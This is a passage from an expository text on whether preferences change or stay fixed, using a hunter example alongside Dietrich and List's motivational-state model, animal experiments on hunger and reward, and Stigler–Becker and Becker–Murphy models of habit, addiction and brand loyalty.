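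In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List set out a version of this idea. Each option either has or lacks each property in a given set. The person's motivational state, M, is the set of properties that currently move the person, and a fixed weighing relation ranks combinations of properties. In state M, the person likes option *x* at least as much as option *y* if and only if the properties in M that *x* has rank at least as high as the properties in M that *y* has.

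Suppose the hunter at first cares only about whether an option feeds him and whether it is easy. Then his daughter is born, and he begins to care about keeping up the family tradition of hunting. He had always known about the tradition, but it hadn't motivated him.

| Option | Properties that move him before | Properties that move him after |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | Feeds him | Feeds him, traditional |
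| Buy food | Feeds him, easy | Feeds him, easy |
| Stay at home hungry | Easy | Easy |

Suppose his weighing relation ranks "feeds him, traditional" first, then "feeds him, easy", then "feeds him", then "easy". Before the birth he prefers buying to hunting, and afterwards he prefers hunting. The same weighing relation produces both rankings.

Two axioms connect motivational states and preferences.

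1. If two options have the same properties among those in M, the person is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties start to move the person, the ranking of two options that have none of the new properties stays the same.

The hunter satisfies the second axiom because buying food and going hungry have nothing to do with tradition, and he ranks them the same way before and after. If he had started to prefer going hungry to buying food, something other than tradition would have to have changed.

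Dietrich and List prove that a person's preferences across motivational states satisfy these axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates all those preferences. The theorem requires that, for any two motivational states the person could be in, there is a third possible state in which only the properties common to both motivate the person. Otherwise the states may overlap too little to tie the different rankings together.

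A stronger version of the second axiom also keeps the ranking fixed when both options have the new property. Dietrich and List don't insist on it, because properties can interact. For example, hunting alone and hunting with his brother might both be traditional for the hunter. He might prefer to hunt alone for the quiet until tradition starts to matter to him, and then prefer to hunt with his brother because sharing the day is part of the tradition.

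The 2011 paper gets a more familiar result for options that vary continuously along several dimensions, such as the amount of food and the amount of effort. If at least three dimensions can each affect preferences on their own, then similar axioms hold if and only if we can write the person's utility as a sum over the set S of dimensions that currently matter:

u_S(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), for each dimension j in S

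Here xⱼ is the option's position on dimension j and vⱼ is the value the person gives to that position. The totals in the hunter's original table are sums of this kind. If tradition comes to be worth 3 to him, hunting rises from 7 to 10 and overtakes buying, which stays at 9, even if his values for food, effort and enjoyment stay the same.

Dietrich and List argue that we can make a model like this testable by adding a hypothesis about which motivational states are possible, which circumstances produce them, or how the person weighs properties. Without such a hypothesis, the model might seem able to explain anything, since we can always say that a different property has started to matter. Suppose the hypothesis is that at most three properties can motivate someone at once. Options can then differ in only eight combinations of those properties, so a person who strictly ranks nine options refutes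 the hypothesis.

The model also complicates the reversal test. Closing the shop may change the hunter's motives, perhaps because tradition seems unimportant when he needs to eat. Dietrich and List stress that properties can stop mattering as well as start. So a preference that returns as soon as the shop closes could result from changed motives as well as changed options.

### Is the weighing relation a utility function?

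Someone looking for the stable part of the hunter's preferences might hope to find it in the weighing relation. Dietrich and List allow us to read this relation as a fundamental preference over options as the person perceives them. On this reading, the hunter's preferences never changed. He used to see a day's hunting as dinner, and he now sees it as dinner and a tradition.

Numbers cannot always represent the weighing relation, because it has to be complete and transitive only among combinations that come up in the same motivational state. Suppose the hunter can keep only two of food, ease and tradition in mind at once. He ranks food above ease, ease above tradition, and tradition above food. His preferences are consistent in each state, but the overall relation is circular, so no utility function fits it. The additive version avoids this problem because it gives every combination a total.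 Even then, the function predicts what he will do only if we also know which dimensions matter to him at the time.

It is hard to find out what changed, according to Schwarz in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. Schwarz regards Dietrich and List's model as a rebranded form of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method that values options by combinations of their properties, except that the relevant properties can vary. Schwarz likes the standard method but thinks Dietrich and List don't explain what makes a property relevant. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. We would predict the same choice if we said the person cared only about the colour of the cup. We could define the relevant properties as the person's reasons for the preference, but then we can't also use the model to explain what a reason is.

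Further choices can help in the cup example, since we can serve the coffee in a blue cup and see what the person chooses. The circularity is a more serious problem for Dietrich and List, who claim to have a theory of reasons, than for someone who only wants to predict behaviour.

Schwarz also distinguishes a person's reasons for acting from their basic desires. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but most people have no basic desire about rain. They want to stay dry, and rain affects how they can do so. Similarly, the open shop is a reason for the hunter to leave his rifle at home, but he need not ultimately care whether the shop is open. If we listed "the shop is open" as a property that motivates him, we would mistake a change of opportunity for a change of motive.

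The fixed weighing relation is also a strong assumption. Strohmaier and Messerli see no principle of rationality that would force people to weigh sets of reasons the same way forever, and they doubt that any law of psychology does. Suppose the hunter used to dislike anything traditional and now likes it. Tradition mattered to him all along, but its value went from −3 to 3. Dietrich and List's model doesn't cover this case because the weighing itself changed.

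### Are any preferences fundamental?

If every preference depends on beliefs, it is unclear what a change in "fundamental desires" would be. The economist Ken Binmore defends what he calls Aesop's principle, that preferences, beliefs and judgements of what is feasible should be independent of one another. The fox in the fable breaks this principle by deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) objects that most preferences ought to depend on beliefs, as a preference for a raincoat depends on beliefs about the weather.

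Bradley takes Binmore to be talking only about intrinsic preferences, which nothing a person learned could change, though a blow to the head might. But then the principle is true more or less by definition, and Bradley sees no reason to think people have any such preferences. We want to be rich and healthy, but not if it would make others envious enough to kill us. Even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on what we believe about the two flavors.

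Strohmaier and Messerli defend fundamental preferences in their own weaker sense, meaning preferences that rest on no others but that new information can change. They argue that without any, every preference would rest on another, and the chain would either go on forever or loop back on itself. A finite brain can't store an infinite chain. A loop would be a strange kind of justification, since someone could prefer philosophy to finance because they prefer thought to money, and prefer thought to money because they prefer philosophy to finance.

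This argument will not convince someone who thinks that preferences support one another in a web. But Strohmaier and Messerli argue that even in a web, we can distinguish changes that begin with a belief from changes that begin with a desire, and that most of what they want to say about preference change still holds. Diagnosing the hunter requires only that distinction, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on who is right about fundamental preferences.

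The two definitions give very different results in the case of the letter that brings news of a death and ends someone's desire for company. By the standard that Bradley attributes to Binmore, the desire was not intrinsic, because information ended it. By Strohmaier and Messerli's standard, it was still fundamental. So when a change follows a piece of news, we can't conclude that only a derived preference has changed.

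We can use rigidity to check. Before the letter arrived, we could have asked the person whether they wanted to go to parties, supposing this death had happened. If they would have said no, they only learned from the letter which of their existing conditional preferences applied, and classical conditioning describes the change. If they would have said yes but now want to stay at home, the conditional preference itself has changed.

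The question is easy to misunderstand, because Bradley's conditional preferences are present attitudes to a supposed situation, not forecasts. Someone might correctly predict that grief would make them refuse every invitation, and still want their friends to insist that they go out if they were grieving. If we record the prediction as a preference, we will conclude that the letter changed only their information.

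## Testing the effects of hunger and free food

Closing the shop changes both the hunter's hunger and his options. Experimenters have separated the two, mostly in animals. Some vary how much an animal needs food and see how much it then values the food. Others make food free and see whether the animal keeps working for it.

### Reward as a step towards a set point

The hunter's table gives being fed a fixed value of 10, but dinner is worth less to a man who has just had lunch. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a rule for how much less. The body tries to keep quantities such as glucose, water and temperature near ideal levels, called set points. Keramati and Gutkin define an animal's drive as its distance from those set points, and the reward from an outcome as the amount by which it reduces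 drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose only energy matters, its set point is 100, and drive is the squared distance from the set point, divided by 100. A meal adds 30 units of energy.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Energy after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 90 | 1 | 15 |
| 75 | 6.25 | 105 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 90 | 1 | 120 | 4 | −3 |

At 90, the meal overshoots the set point and leaves the animal worse off. The animal follows the same rule when it eats in the morning and when it refuses the same food at noon, though an observer might report a change of preference. This is state-dependent utility, where the relevant state is the body's.

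Under this rule, the hunter's value of 10 for a meal corresponds to an energy level of about 68. His other numbers can stay the same. Before counting the meal, hunting lowers his utility by 3 (effort of 4, less enjoyment of 1) and buying lowers it by 1. Before the shop opens, he hunts whenever his energy is below 80, the level at which a meal is worth exactly 3. Afterwards, he buys whenever it is below about 83. Buying is better than hunting by 2 however hungry he is, so under this rule hunger never makes him hunt while the shop is open. If we see him hunt while the shop is open, but only on days when he is hungry, the rule leaves out some effect of hunger on his choice.

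The squared distance is a special case. In the general version, with set points hᵢ* and current levels hᵢ,

drive = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

and the simplified rule sets n = 2 and m = 1. Keramati and Gutkin recommend n > m > 1, because then one need can reduce the value of satisfying another, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. With m = 1 the needs simply add up and don't interact. The simple version does still produce caution about risk. At an energy level of 60, a certain meal of 15 is worth 9.75, while an even chance of a meal of 30 is worth only 7.5.

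Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximizes its discounted future reward will keep its discounted distance from the set points as small as possible. This result depends on discounting, because without it the animal would have no reason to avoid starving before it eats. An animal that falls from 60 to 20 loses 48 in reward, and if it then eats its way up to 90 it gains 63. Without discounting, the total is 15, the same as if it had gone straight from 60 to 90.

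One difficulty is that animals respond to food before it nourishes them. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount directly into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste to estimate what food or drink will do for their bodies. That would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it contains energy but has none. So the hunter may value two equally nourishing meals differently if one tastes of venison.

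### Salt that rats had always hated

If need determines value, a new need should be able to make something attractive for the first time. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this on 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and backed away from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

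The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers first presented the levers without any liquid. As soon as the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and chewed it. They showed no more interest than before in the other two levers. They could not have learned from experience that the salt was now worth having, because it had always tasted disgusting to them. Some days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

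Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, had already found that a new bodily state could make rats want a cue for something they had never liked. Sotala cites this result to argue that a definition of human values must let values vary with the state of the body.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes how such a switch could work. The animal stores a learned value for the cue, and its bodily state adjusts that value each time it meets the cue. The adjustment depends on a number κ, which is 1 if the body is in the same state as during learning. For ordinary changes in appetite, the model multiplies the learned reward by κ. Multiplying by a positive number can't turn disgust, a negative value, into desire, a positive one, so for salt the model adds log κ instead. If log κ is 2, a learned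 reward of −1.3 becomes 0.7. The stored value stays the same, which is why the animal can switch back. But the model gives no way to calculate κ in advance, so it describes the reversal better than it predicts it.

These results make it more plausible that hunger could make hunting itself attractive. The lever was only a signal for salt, yet the rats chewed it before they had tasted any salt in their new state. Fresh tracks or a rifle might similarly attract a hungry man. However, the researchers did not offer salt beside the lever, so we don't know whether the rats would have ignored the lever if they could have had the salt directly.

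### Having to taste it first

Animals do not always adjust this quickly. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have argued that an animal often has to taste a food in a new bodily state before it changes how hard it works for that food. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before the training, half of the rats had tried the drink while thirsty and half while not thirsty. After the training, the researchers let half of each group drink all the water they wanted. They then gave all the rats the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The table gives the number of presses in this test as a percentage of the number in the last training session.

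| | Thirsty at the test | Not thirsty at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried the drink when thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Had tried the drink when not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed less only if they had already tried the drink when not thirsty. The others pressed at least as much as the thirsty rats, as if they didn't know that the drink was now worth less to them. With only eight rats in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the 40 per cent group pressed reliably less than the rest.

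A second experiment ruled out the possibility that these rats were just less active. In it, 36 rats earned one drink by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. Once they were no longer thirsty, they cut back on whichever action had earned the drink they had previously tried when not thirsty.

Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found the same pattern with hunger and food pellets. After longer training, a brief chance to eat the pellets on a full stomach no longer reduced the rats' lever pressing, though a longer one did. The researchers traced this to the number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, rather than to a habit built up by the amount of pressing they had done.

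Rats can revalue a salt lever instantly, but they need to taste a drink again before they stop working for it. Robinson and Berridge think the difference is that the salt lever was a distinctive signal for salt, and the rats got the salt without having to do anything. The post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* proposes that the difference depends on how far away the food is, in time and number of steps. The salt had always arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas in the other experiments the rat had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and open its flap.

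The post describes an observation by Balleine that supports the second explanation. Rats that had trained while hungry and were now full pressed the lever eagerly but then did not open the flap. The flap may have smelled of food, which would make it a signal too. But the post also describes a later experiment in which tasting the food again mattered more for distant results than for immediate ones.

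If people are anything like this, a man who has only ever hunted while hungry might set out on a full stomach and lose interest once he has a deer in his sights. His first few trips after the shop opens are therefore poor evidence that he loves hunting. A better test is whether he still goes after he has hunted well fed several times.

### What starlings remember

The set-point rule fits starlings less well. *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings* describes an experiment in which 12 wild-caught birds were trained to peck two coloured keys that gave identical food. The birds learned about one key when hungry and the other after eating. Given a choice, they preferred the key they had learned about when hungry.

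Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005), in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, measured how strong this preference was by varying the delay before food arrived. The key from the well-fed sessions always delivered food after 10 seconds. When the key from the hungry sessions also took 10 seconds, the birds strongly preferred it, and they became indifferent only when it took 17.5 seconds. They were not confused about the delays, and how hungry they were when they chose made no difference.

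The preference makes sense if birds remember how rewarding the food was when they ate it. In the earlier table, a meal was worth 15 at an energy level of 60 and 6 at a level of 75. A bird that remembered only those two values would choose the first key however hungry it was at the time of the choice. A bird that worked out the value of each meal when choosing would value two identical meals equally and take the faster one.

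Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, report similar results in pigeons, fish and grasshoppers. They think the mechanism usually works well in the wild, where the sources animals use when food is scarce tend to matter most to their survival.

Past effort can have a similar effect. Starlings that had flown back and forth to earn food from several sources later preferred the source that had taken more flights, even when they no longer had to fly for it. Kacelnik and colleagues point out that these birds were not choosing to work harder. Similarly, if the hunter takes venison over beef at a friend's table, it may be because he used to get venison only after a hard day on an empty stomach, which doesn't mean he wants another such day.

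Differences in hunger can also make an animal look inconsistent when it isn't. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) found that adding an inferior option affected which of the better options starlings chose, an apparent violation of the usual consistency conditions. They show that differences in hunger can produce this effect, because animals have to learn about their options by repeatedly experiencing them, and a different set of options can leave them more or less hungry.

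The starling results make it harder to fit a utility function to the hunter. We may need to know how hungry he was when he learned to hunt, as well as how hungry he is today, and there is probably no record of his earlier hunger.

### Choosing next week's snack

Unlike a starling, the hunter can tell us what he would do if he were hungry. But when people predict what they would want, they tend to be swayed by how they feel at the time, which economists call projection bias. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. The employees chose a week ahead between fruit and less healthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. They knew at which of those two times the snack would arrive. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy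 snack.

| | Snack to arrive in the late afternoon | Snack to arrive after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose in the late afternoon | 78% | 44% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People partly allowed for how hungry they would be, choosing more unhealthy snacks for the late afternoon. But being hungry when they chose also raised the share of unhealthy choices by about 20 percentage points, even though today's hunger doesn't affect what someone will want next week. Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day, so some of the difference may have come from tiredness or boredom.

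When the snacks arrived, the researchers let everyone choose again. About 70 per cent of those who had chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about 5 per cent of those who had chosen something unhealthy switched to fruit. Projection bias can't explain this, because even people who had been hungry both times switched. Read and van Leeuwen think people give extra weight to immediate pleasure. Suppose fruit brings 25 units of benefit when eaten and 200 later, chocolate brings 100 when eaten and 100 later, and people count any benefit that isn't immediate at half its value. On the day, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate is worth 100 + 50 = 150. A week ahead, all the benefits are in the future and count at half, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100.

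So if we ask the hunter after a good dinner whether he would hunt again if the shop closed, he will probably underestimate how much he would want to. It would be better to ask him before breakfast, when he is hungry.

### Working for free food

Suppose someone leaves free meat at the hunter's door every day. Being fed without effort is worth 10 to him, while hunting is still worth 7. He would hunt for his dinner only if his enjoyment of hunting were worth more than 4, enough to make up for the effort. If he stops, we learn that his enjoyment is worth less than 4, though he may still like hunting a good deal. If he carries on, he must be getting something from hunting besides the meat, but it needn't be enjoyment.

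Many animals keep working for food when they can get the same food for free. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen gave 200 rats a choice between pressing a bar for food pellets and eating the same pellets from a dish. Many kept pressing the bar, and rats that had earned more pellets that way beforehand pressed more. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading and have since observed it in many other species.

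These animals may be working for food to gather information rather than because they like to work. An animal that keeps sampling other sources of food will know where to go if the free food runs out. When experimenters remove the best source, animals that have been contrafreeloading seem to know which of the others is best. Starlings and chickens also contrafreeload less when they are hungry, which makes sense if they can put off exploring until they have eaten. If hunger made the work itself more attractive, we would expect them to contrafreeload more.

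The hunter might similarly go out once a month to keep track of the deer in case the shop closes. This would give hunting instrumental value even though he has no use for the meat. We could test for this motive by telling him where the deer are, or by convincing him that the shop will stay open. If he hunted only to get the information, he would then stop.

Cats are an exception. Mikel Delgado and colleagues gave 17 indoor cats a choice between food in a puzzle and food in an open tray, over ten half-hour sessions. The cats ate more from the tray and usually went to it first. But cats don't hunt only to eat. In a 1976 study by Robert Adamec, cats left a meal to kill a rat and then went back to the meal.

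Martina Cecchetti and colleagues ran a 12-week trial with 355 cats in 219 households in south-west England, all of which already fed their cats. Owners counted the prey their cats brought home. Compared with a control group, the number fell by 36 per cent in households that switched to a grain-free food rich in meat and by 25 per cent in households that played with the cat for five to ten minutes a day. It rose by 33 per cent in households that introduced puzzle feeders.

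The effect of the diet suggests that the cats' ordinary food did not fully replace prey, perhaps because it lacked some nutrient. If so, some of the hunting that owners might have put down to instinct or pleasure was for food. The effect of play suggests that cats did some of the rest for the activity itself, which chasing a toy can partly replace. But most of the hunting continued despite both changes. The puzzle feeders may have increased hunting by leaving some cats hungry or frustrated. The trial couldn't detect prey that cats ate or abandoned outdoors, so a cat that brought less home had not necessarily killed less.

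### People who hunt when they could shop

Most hunters in rich countries could buy their meat, so we can ask them why they hunt. In a 2013 telephone survey, the research firm Responsive Management asked American hunters for their most important reason. Of those surveyed, 35 per cent said meat, up from 22 per cent in 2006, and most of the others said sport and recreation or time with family and friends.

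Even with shops everywhere, about a third of these hunters said they hunted mainly for the meat. They may prefer venison to anything the shops sell, or they may be saving money. It is also hard to infer tastes from such answers because the increase came after a recession, which could have made free meat more valuable to people who enjoyed hunting as much as before. The survey also allowed only one main reason, so it counts someone who hunts mainly for meat but would gladly hunt without getting any the same as someone who hates hunting.

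A field experiment in Tapauá, a town in the Brazilian Amazon, came closer to imitating the opening of a shop. Willandia Chaves and colleagues gave some households discount coupons for chicken. These households ate more chicken, but no less wild meat. An information campaign with community activities but no coupons cut the amount of wild meat that households ate by about 62 per cent. If wild meat had just been a source of protein, cheaper chicken should have replaced some of it. But the experiment measured what people ate and not whether they hunted, so it is evidence about the value of the meat rather than of hunting. We also can't tell from it whether the campaign changed people's tastes, their beliefs, or their sense of what the neighbours would think.

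To find out whether hunting has intrinsic value for someone, it would be better to take away the meat he gets from it than to give him free meat. Many anglers already put back every fish they catch, so they can't be fishing for food. We could ask the hunter to give all his meat to a stranger. If he still went hunting, it wouldn't be for food, though it might be for the exercise or his friend's company.

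## Explaining skill, habit and addiction with fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take this as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to taste, but Stigler and Becker compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. When behaviour changes, they think economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, both understood very broadly. They would look for such a change if the hunter kept going out after giving away all his meat, whereas most people would say that years of hunting had given him a taste for it.

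They don't claim to prove this. They ask readers to judge it by whether it explains more than the assumption that tastes change, and they apply it to four cases that seem to count against it: addiction, habit, advertising and fashion.

### Making things from what we buy

In Stigler and Becker's model, people don't get utility directly from what they buy. They get it from "commodities" such as nourishment or the appreciation of music, which they make at home from goods, time and skill:

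U = U(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₘ)

Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skill, other inputs)

Each Z is an amount of some commodity, and the production function f gives the amount that a person can make from the inputs. No shop sells these commodities, but each has a shadow price, which is what it costs the person to make one more unit. Suppose a bowl of soup takes half an hour and ingredients worth 2, and the cook's time is worth 10 an hour. The shadow price of the soup is 2 + 5 = 7. It is 4 for a cook who can make the soup in twelve minutes. The faster cook will probably make more soup, even if they like it no more than the slower cook does.

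The hunter makes nourishment. A day's worth takes a net effort (effort less enjoyment) of 3 if he hunts and 1 if he buys food. When the shop opens, his taste for nourishment stays the same, and he switches to the way of making it that takes less net effort. He should also consume a little more, as people do when a price falls. Under the set-point rule he does, because he buys food on some days when he would not have been hungry enough to hunt.

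So far, this is much the same as assigning utility to outcomes instead of acts. Stigler and Becker add that the cost of a commodity depends on skill, or consumption capital, which people build up through what they do.

### Why practice makes music cheaper

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker think the taste stays the same and the listener gets better at listening. Suppose that

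appreciation = hours × skill

and that an hour is worth 10 to the listener. With a skill of 1, each unit of appreciation costs 10. If skill doubles, the same hour produces twice as much, so each unit costs 5. Suppose also that the listener's utility from music is always 20 × √appreciation. The listener will keep going until one more unit is worth only what it costs.

| Skill | Cost of a unit of appreciation | Hours a week | Appreciation |
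|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The listener now spends twice as long on music, with the same utility function as before. The increase depends on how much more appreciation the listener wants when each unit takes less time. Someone who wanted exactly one unit a week would need only half an hour once their skill had doubled. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that time spent on music grows with experience only if demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that a fall in the time needed per unit raises consumption more than proportionately.

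Listening to music also builds skill for later, which lowers its real cost. If an hour of the listener's time is worth 10, and listening now saves time worth 3 in future, the hour effectively costs 7. Young people have longer to benefit from the skill, so they have reason to listen more than their present enjoyment would justify. The same reasoning applies to a boy who goes deer hunting with his father and comes home cold, bored and without a deer, because the trip builds skill he can use later.

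Stigler and Becker explain habit in a similar way. Making a fresh decision every time takes effort, so people are often better off repeating the last one. Suppose comparing butchers costs a shopper 9, meat costs 10, and the price at any one butcher rises by 5 per cent with each purchase. The shopper does best to compare butchers about once every √(2 × 9 ÷ (0.05 × 10)) = 6 purchases. A shopper who misses a bargain at a new butcher's for a few weeks therefore need not have grown attached to the old one.

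When the change is permanent, Stigler and Becker expect older people to adapt less than younger ones. Older people have more skills suited to the old circumstances and fewer years in which to benefit from learning new ones. A man of 70 might therefore keep hunting after the shop opens while his grandson buys meat, even if they have the same tastes. We could test this by comparing him with a man of 70 who has only just taken up hunting. If skill explains why the experienced hunter continues, the newcomer should switch to the shop much more readily.

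### Heroin and "euphoria"

Listening to music builds up the skill, or capital, that people use to enjoy it. Stigler and Becker call an addiction harmful if consumption reduces such capital instead. Their example is heroin, which people use to produce a commodity called "euphoria". The more euphoria someone has had in the past, the less they get from each dose.

Suppose a new heroin user gets one unit of euphoria from each dose and takes 10 doses a week. After a year, each dose produces only half a unit, so the shadow price of euphoria has doubled. If the user cuts back from 10 units of euphoria a week to 8, they need 16 doses, so heroin use rises by 60 per cent even though euphoria falls. If they cut back to 4 units, they need only 8 doses, and heroin use falls.

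In Stigler and Becker's model, heroin use grows because demand for euphoria is insensitive to its price, which reverses the usual explanation that addicts are insensitive to price because they are addicted. They also infer that someone who foresees the effects and uses heroin anyway is better off than if they were prevented from using it. This inference depends heavily on the foresight, and the example doesn't show that real users have any.

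### Preparing for a dearer cigarette

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, develop the idea into a model of someone who plans ahead. A person's utility at any moment depends on current consumption of the addictive good, *c*, on everything else they consume, *y*, and on a stock of past consumption, *S*:

utility = u(y, c, S)

change in S = c − δS

The rate δ measures how quickly the effects of past consumption wear off. The model allows for two familiar features of harmful addictions, tolerance and reinforcement. Tolerance means that a given amount is less satisfying after heavy use, and reinforcement means that consuming more now leads to consuming more later. Becker and Murphy define a good as potentially addictive for a person if it shows reinforcement. For someone who plans ahead, the true cost of a cigarette is its shop price plus the harm it will do to their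 future utility and earnings.

If reinforcement is strong enough, a person's use falls to zero when it starts below a tipping point and rises to a high level when it starts above. A period of stress can therefore push someone into a lasting addiction. Becker and Murphy mention American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped after returning home, but many did not. The model also implies that people will end strong addictions abruptly, because no moderate level of use is stable.

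The most useful prediction concerns a price rise that smokers know is coming. Consider a smoker who has never smoked before and plans for two years. If *c* is the number of packs a week this year, *s* the number last year and *p* the price, suppose that the year's utility is

(12 + ½s)c − ½c² − 9s − pc

Past smoking makes each further pack more attractive (½s) but does harm (9s). The table compares a smoker who maximizes the total over both years with one who considers only the current year.

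| | Price stays at 3 | Price will rise to 6 in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | 6 packs, then 12 | 4 packs, then 8 |
| Ignores the future | 9 packs, then 13.5 | 9 packs, then 10.5 |

The smoker who plans ahead expects the price to rise and cuts back from 6 packs to 4 before it does. Part of the benefit of smoking now is that it makes later cigarettes more satisfying, and this matters less to someone who expects to smoke fewer of them. The smoker who doesn't plan ahead cuts back only when the price goes up.

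The second smoker behaves like the people in the habit-formation models of the economist Robert Pollak and others. In those models, past consumption also enters the utility function directly, but people ignore how today's consumption will affect tomorrow's. Becker and Murphy see the response to an expected price rise as a major way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

They also have some evidence that smokers think about the future. In 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report on the dangers of smoking. By one estimate, cigarette consumption per person eleven years later was 34 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, though the health risks were decades away for them. People who ignored the future completely would not have responded to those risks, although some may have stopped because others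 had begun to disapprove.

Stigler and Becker expected taxes on harmfully addictive goods to have little effect on how much addicts use. But Becker and Murphy later argued that the effect of a lasting price rise grows over time, so long-run demand for addictive goods tends to respond more to price than demand for other goods. When they and Michael Grossman applied the model to cigarettes, they estimated that a 10 per cent rise in price eventually cuts consumption by about 6 per cent. Both predictions assume fixed tastes, so we can infer little about the effect of a tax from that assumption alone.

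### Two descriptions of the same listener

The test with the expected price rise can show whether people plan ahead, but not whether their tastes are fixed. A smoker who believed that smoking would change their tastes, and planned for it, could have the same formula and make the same choices as a smoker with fixed tastes.

The music example has the same problem. The listener's utility from music is

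20√(hours × skill) = (20√skill) × √hours

The description on the left has a fixed taste for appreciation, and skill lets the listener get more appreciation from each hour. The one on the right has a taste for hours of listening, which rises from 20 to about 28 when skill doubles. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that we can describe the behavior either way. If we observe only how long someone listens, we can't tell which description is better. We would need a separate measure of skill, such as whether the listener can pick out the voices in a fugue.

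Becker and Murphy insist that they differ in more than language from people who explain addiction by changing preferences. Many of those people describe an addict as several personalities competing for control. The one that doesn't want to drink joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the one that does. In Becker and Murphy's model, the addict follows one consistent plan, so no part of them has to restrain another. This difference is real, but it concerns whether a person's preferences conflict, and someone could have a single consistent plan for a life in which their tastes change.

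### Shoppers who move house

People who move to another region provide a natural test, because their circumstances change on a particular day while their past stays the same. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010) matched the shopping records of 38,098 American households with a survey of where people had lived. For each of 238 types of product, such as canned soup, they calculated the top brand's share of purchases of the two best-selling brands. These shares vary a good deal from state to state.

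Suppose the top brand's share is 70 per cent in the state someone leaves and 50 per cent in the state they move to. On average, the mover's share drops almost at once to about 58 per cent, which closes 60 per cent of the gap. It then takes more than 20 years to reach 54 per cent, and the researchers could still detect a difference between migrants and locals after 50 years. People who moved after the age of 25 also converged on the habits of their new state, so childhood isn't decisive.

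The researchers fitted a simple habit model to these results:

share bought = 0.62 × share expected from current conditions + 0.38 × stock of past purchases

The stock is an average of the person's past shares, in which each year counts for 2.6 per cent less than the year after it. A year's purchases therefore take about 26 years to lose half their influence. The first term covers prices, advertising and what the shops sell. It corresponds to the hunter's new shop and changes on the day of the move.

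The researchers checked in two ways whether people who move from, say, Ohio to Texas already shop a little like Texans. A small group of people moved during the two years of shopping records, and before moving they bought much the same brands as others in their home state. The researchers also looked at brands launched after people had moved. If migrants were a different kind of person, their home state should have predicted whether they bought these brands too, but it didn't.

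So past experience does seem to affect what people buy, but it is less clear what the stock consists of. Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preferences" as shorthand for willingness to pay, which includes what people have learned about a brand. They say that their data can't fully separate habit from learning, old advertising or the influence of other people. The past had more influence on purchases of heavily advertised products, and of products that people consume around others with the label showing, such as beer, which suggests that the stock includes more than a person's past purchases.

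It also makes a skill like the music listener's seem unlikely. Other researchers have found that people often can't pick out their favourite brand in a blind tasting. Someone who can't tell a cola from its rival probably hasn't become skilled at appreciating it. A defender of fixed tastes could say that the label itself helps produce a commodity such as comfort or belonging, but the shopping records don't support this explanation over a simple liking for the label.

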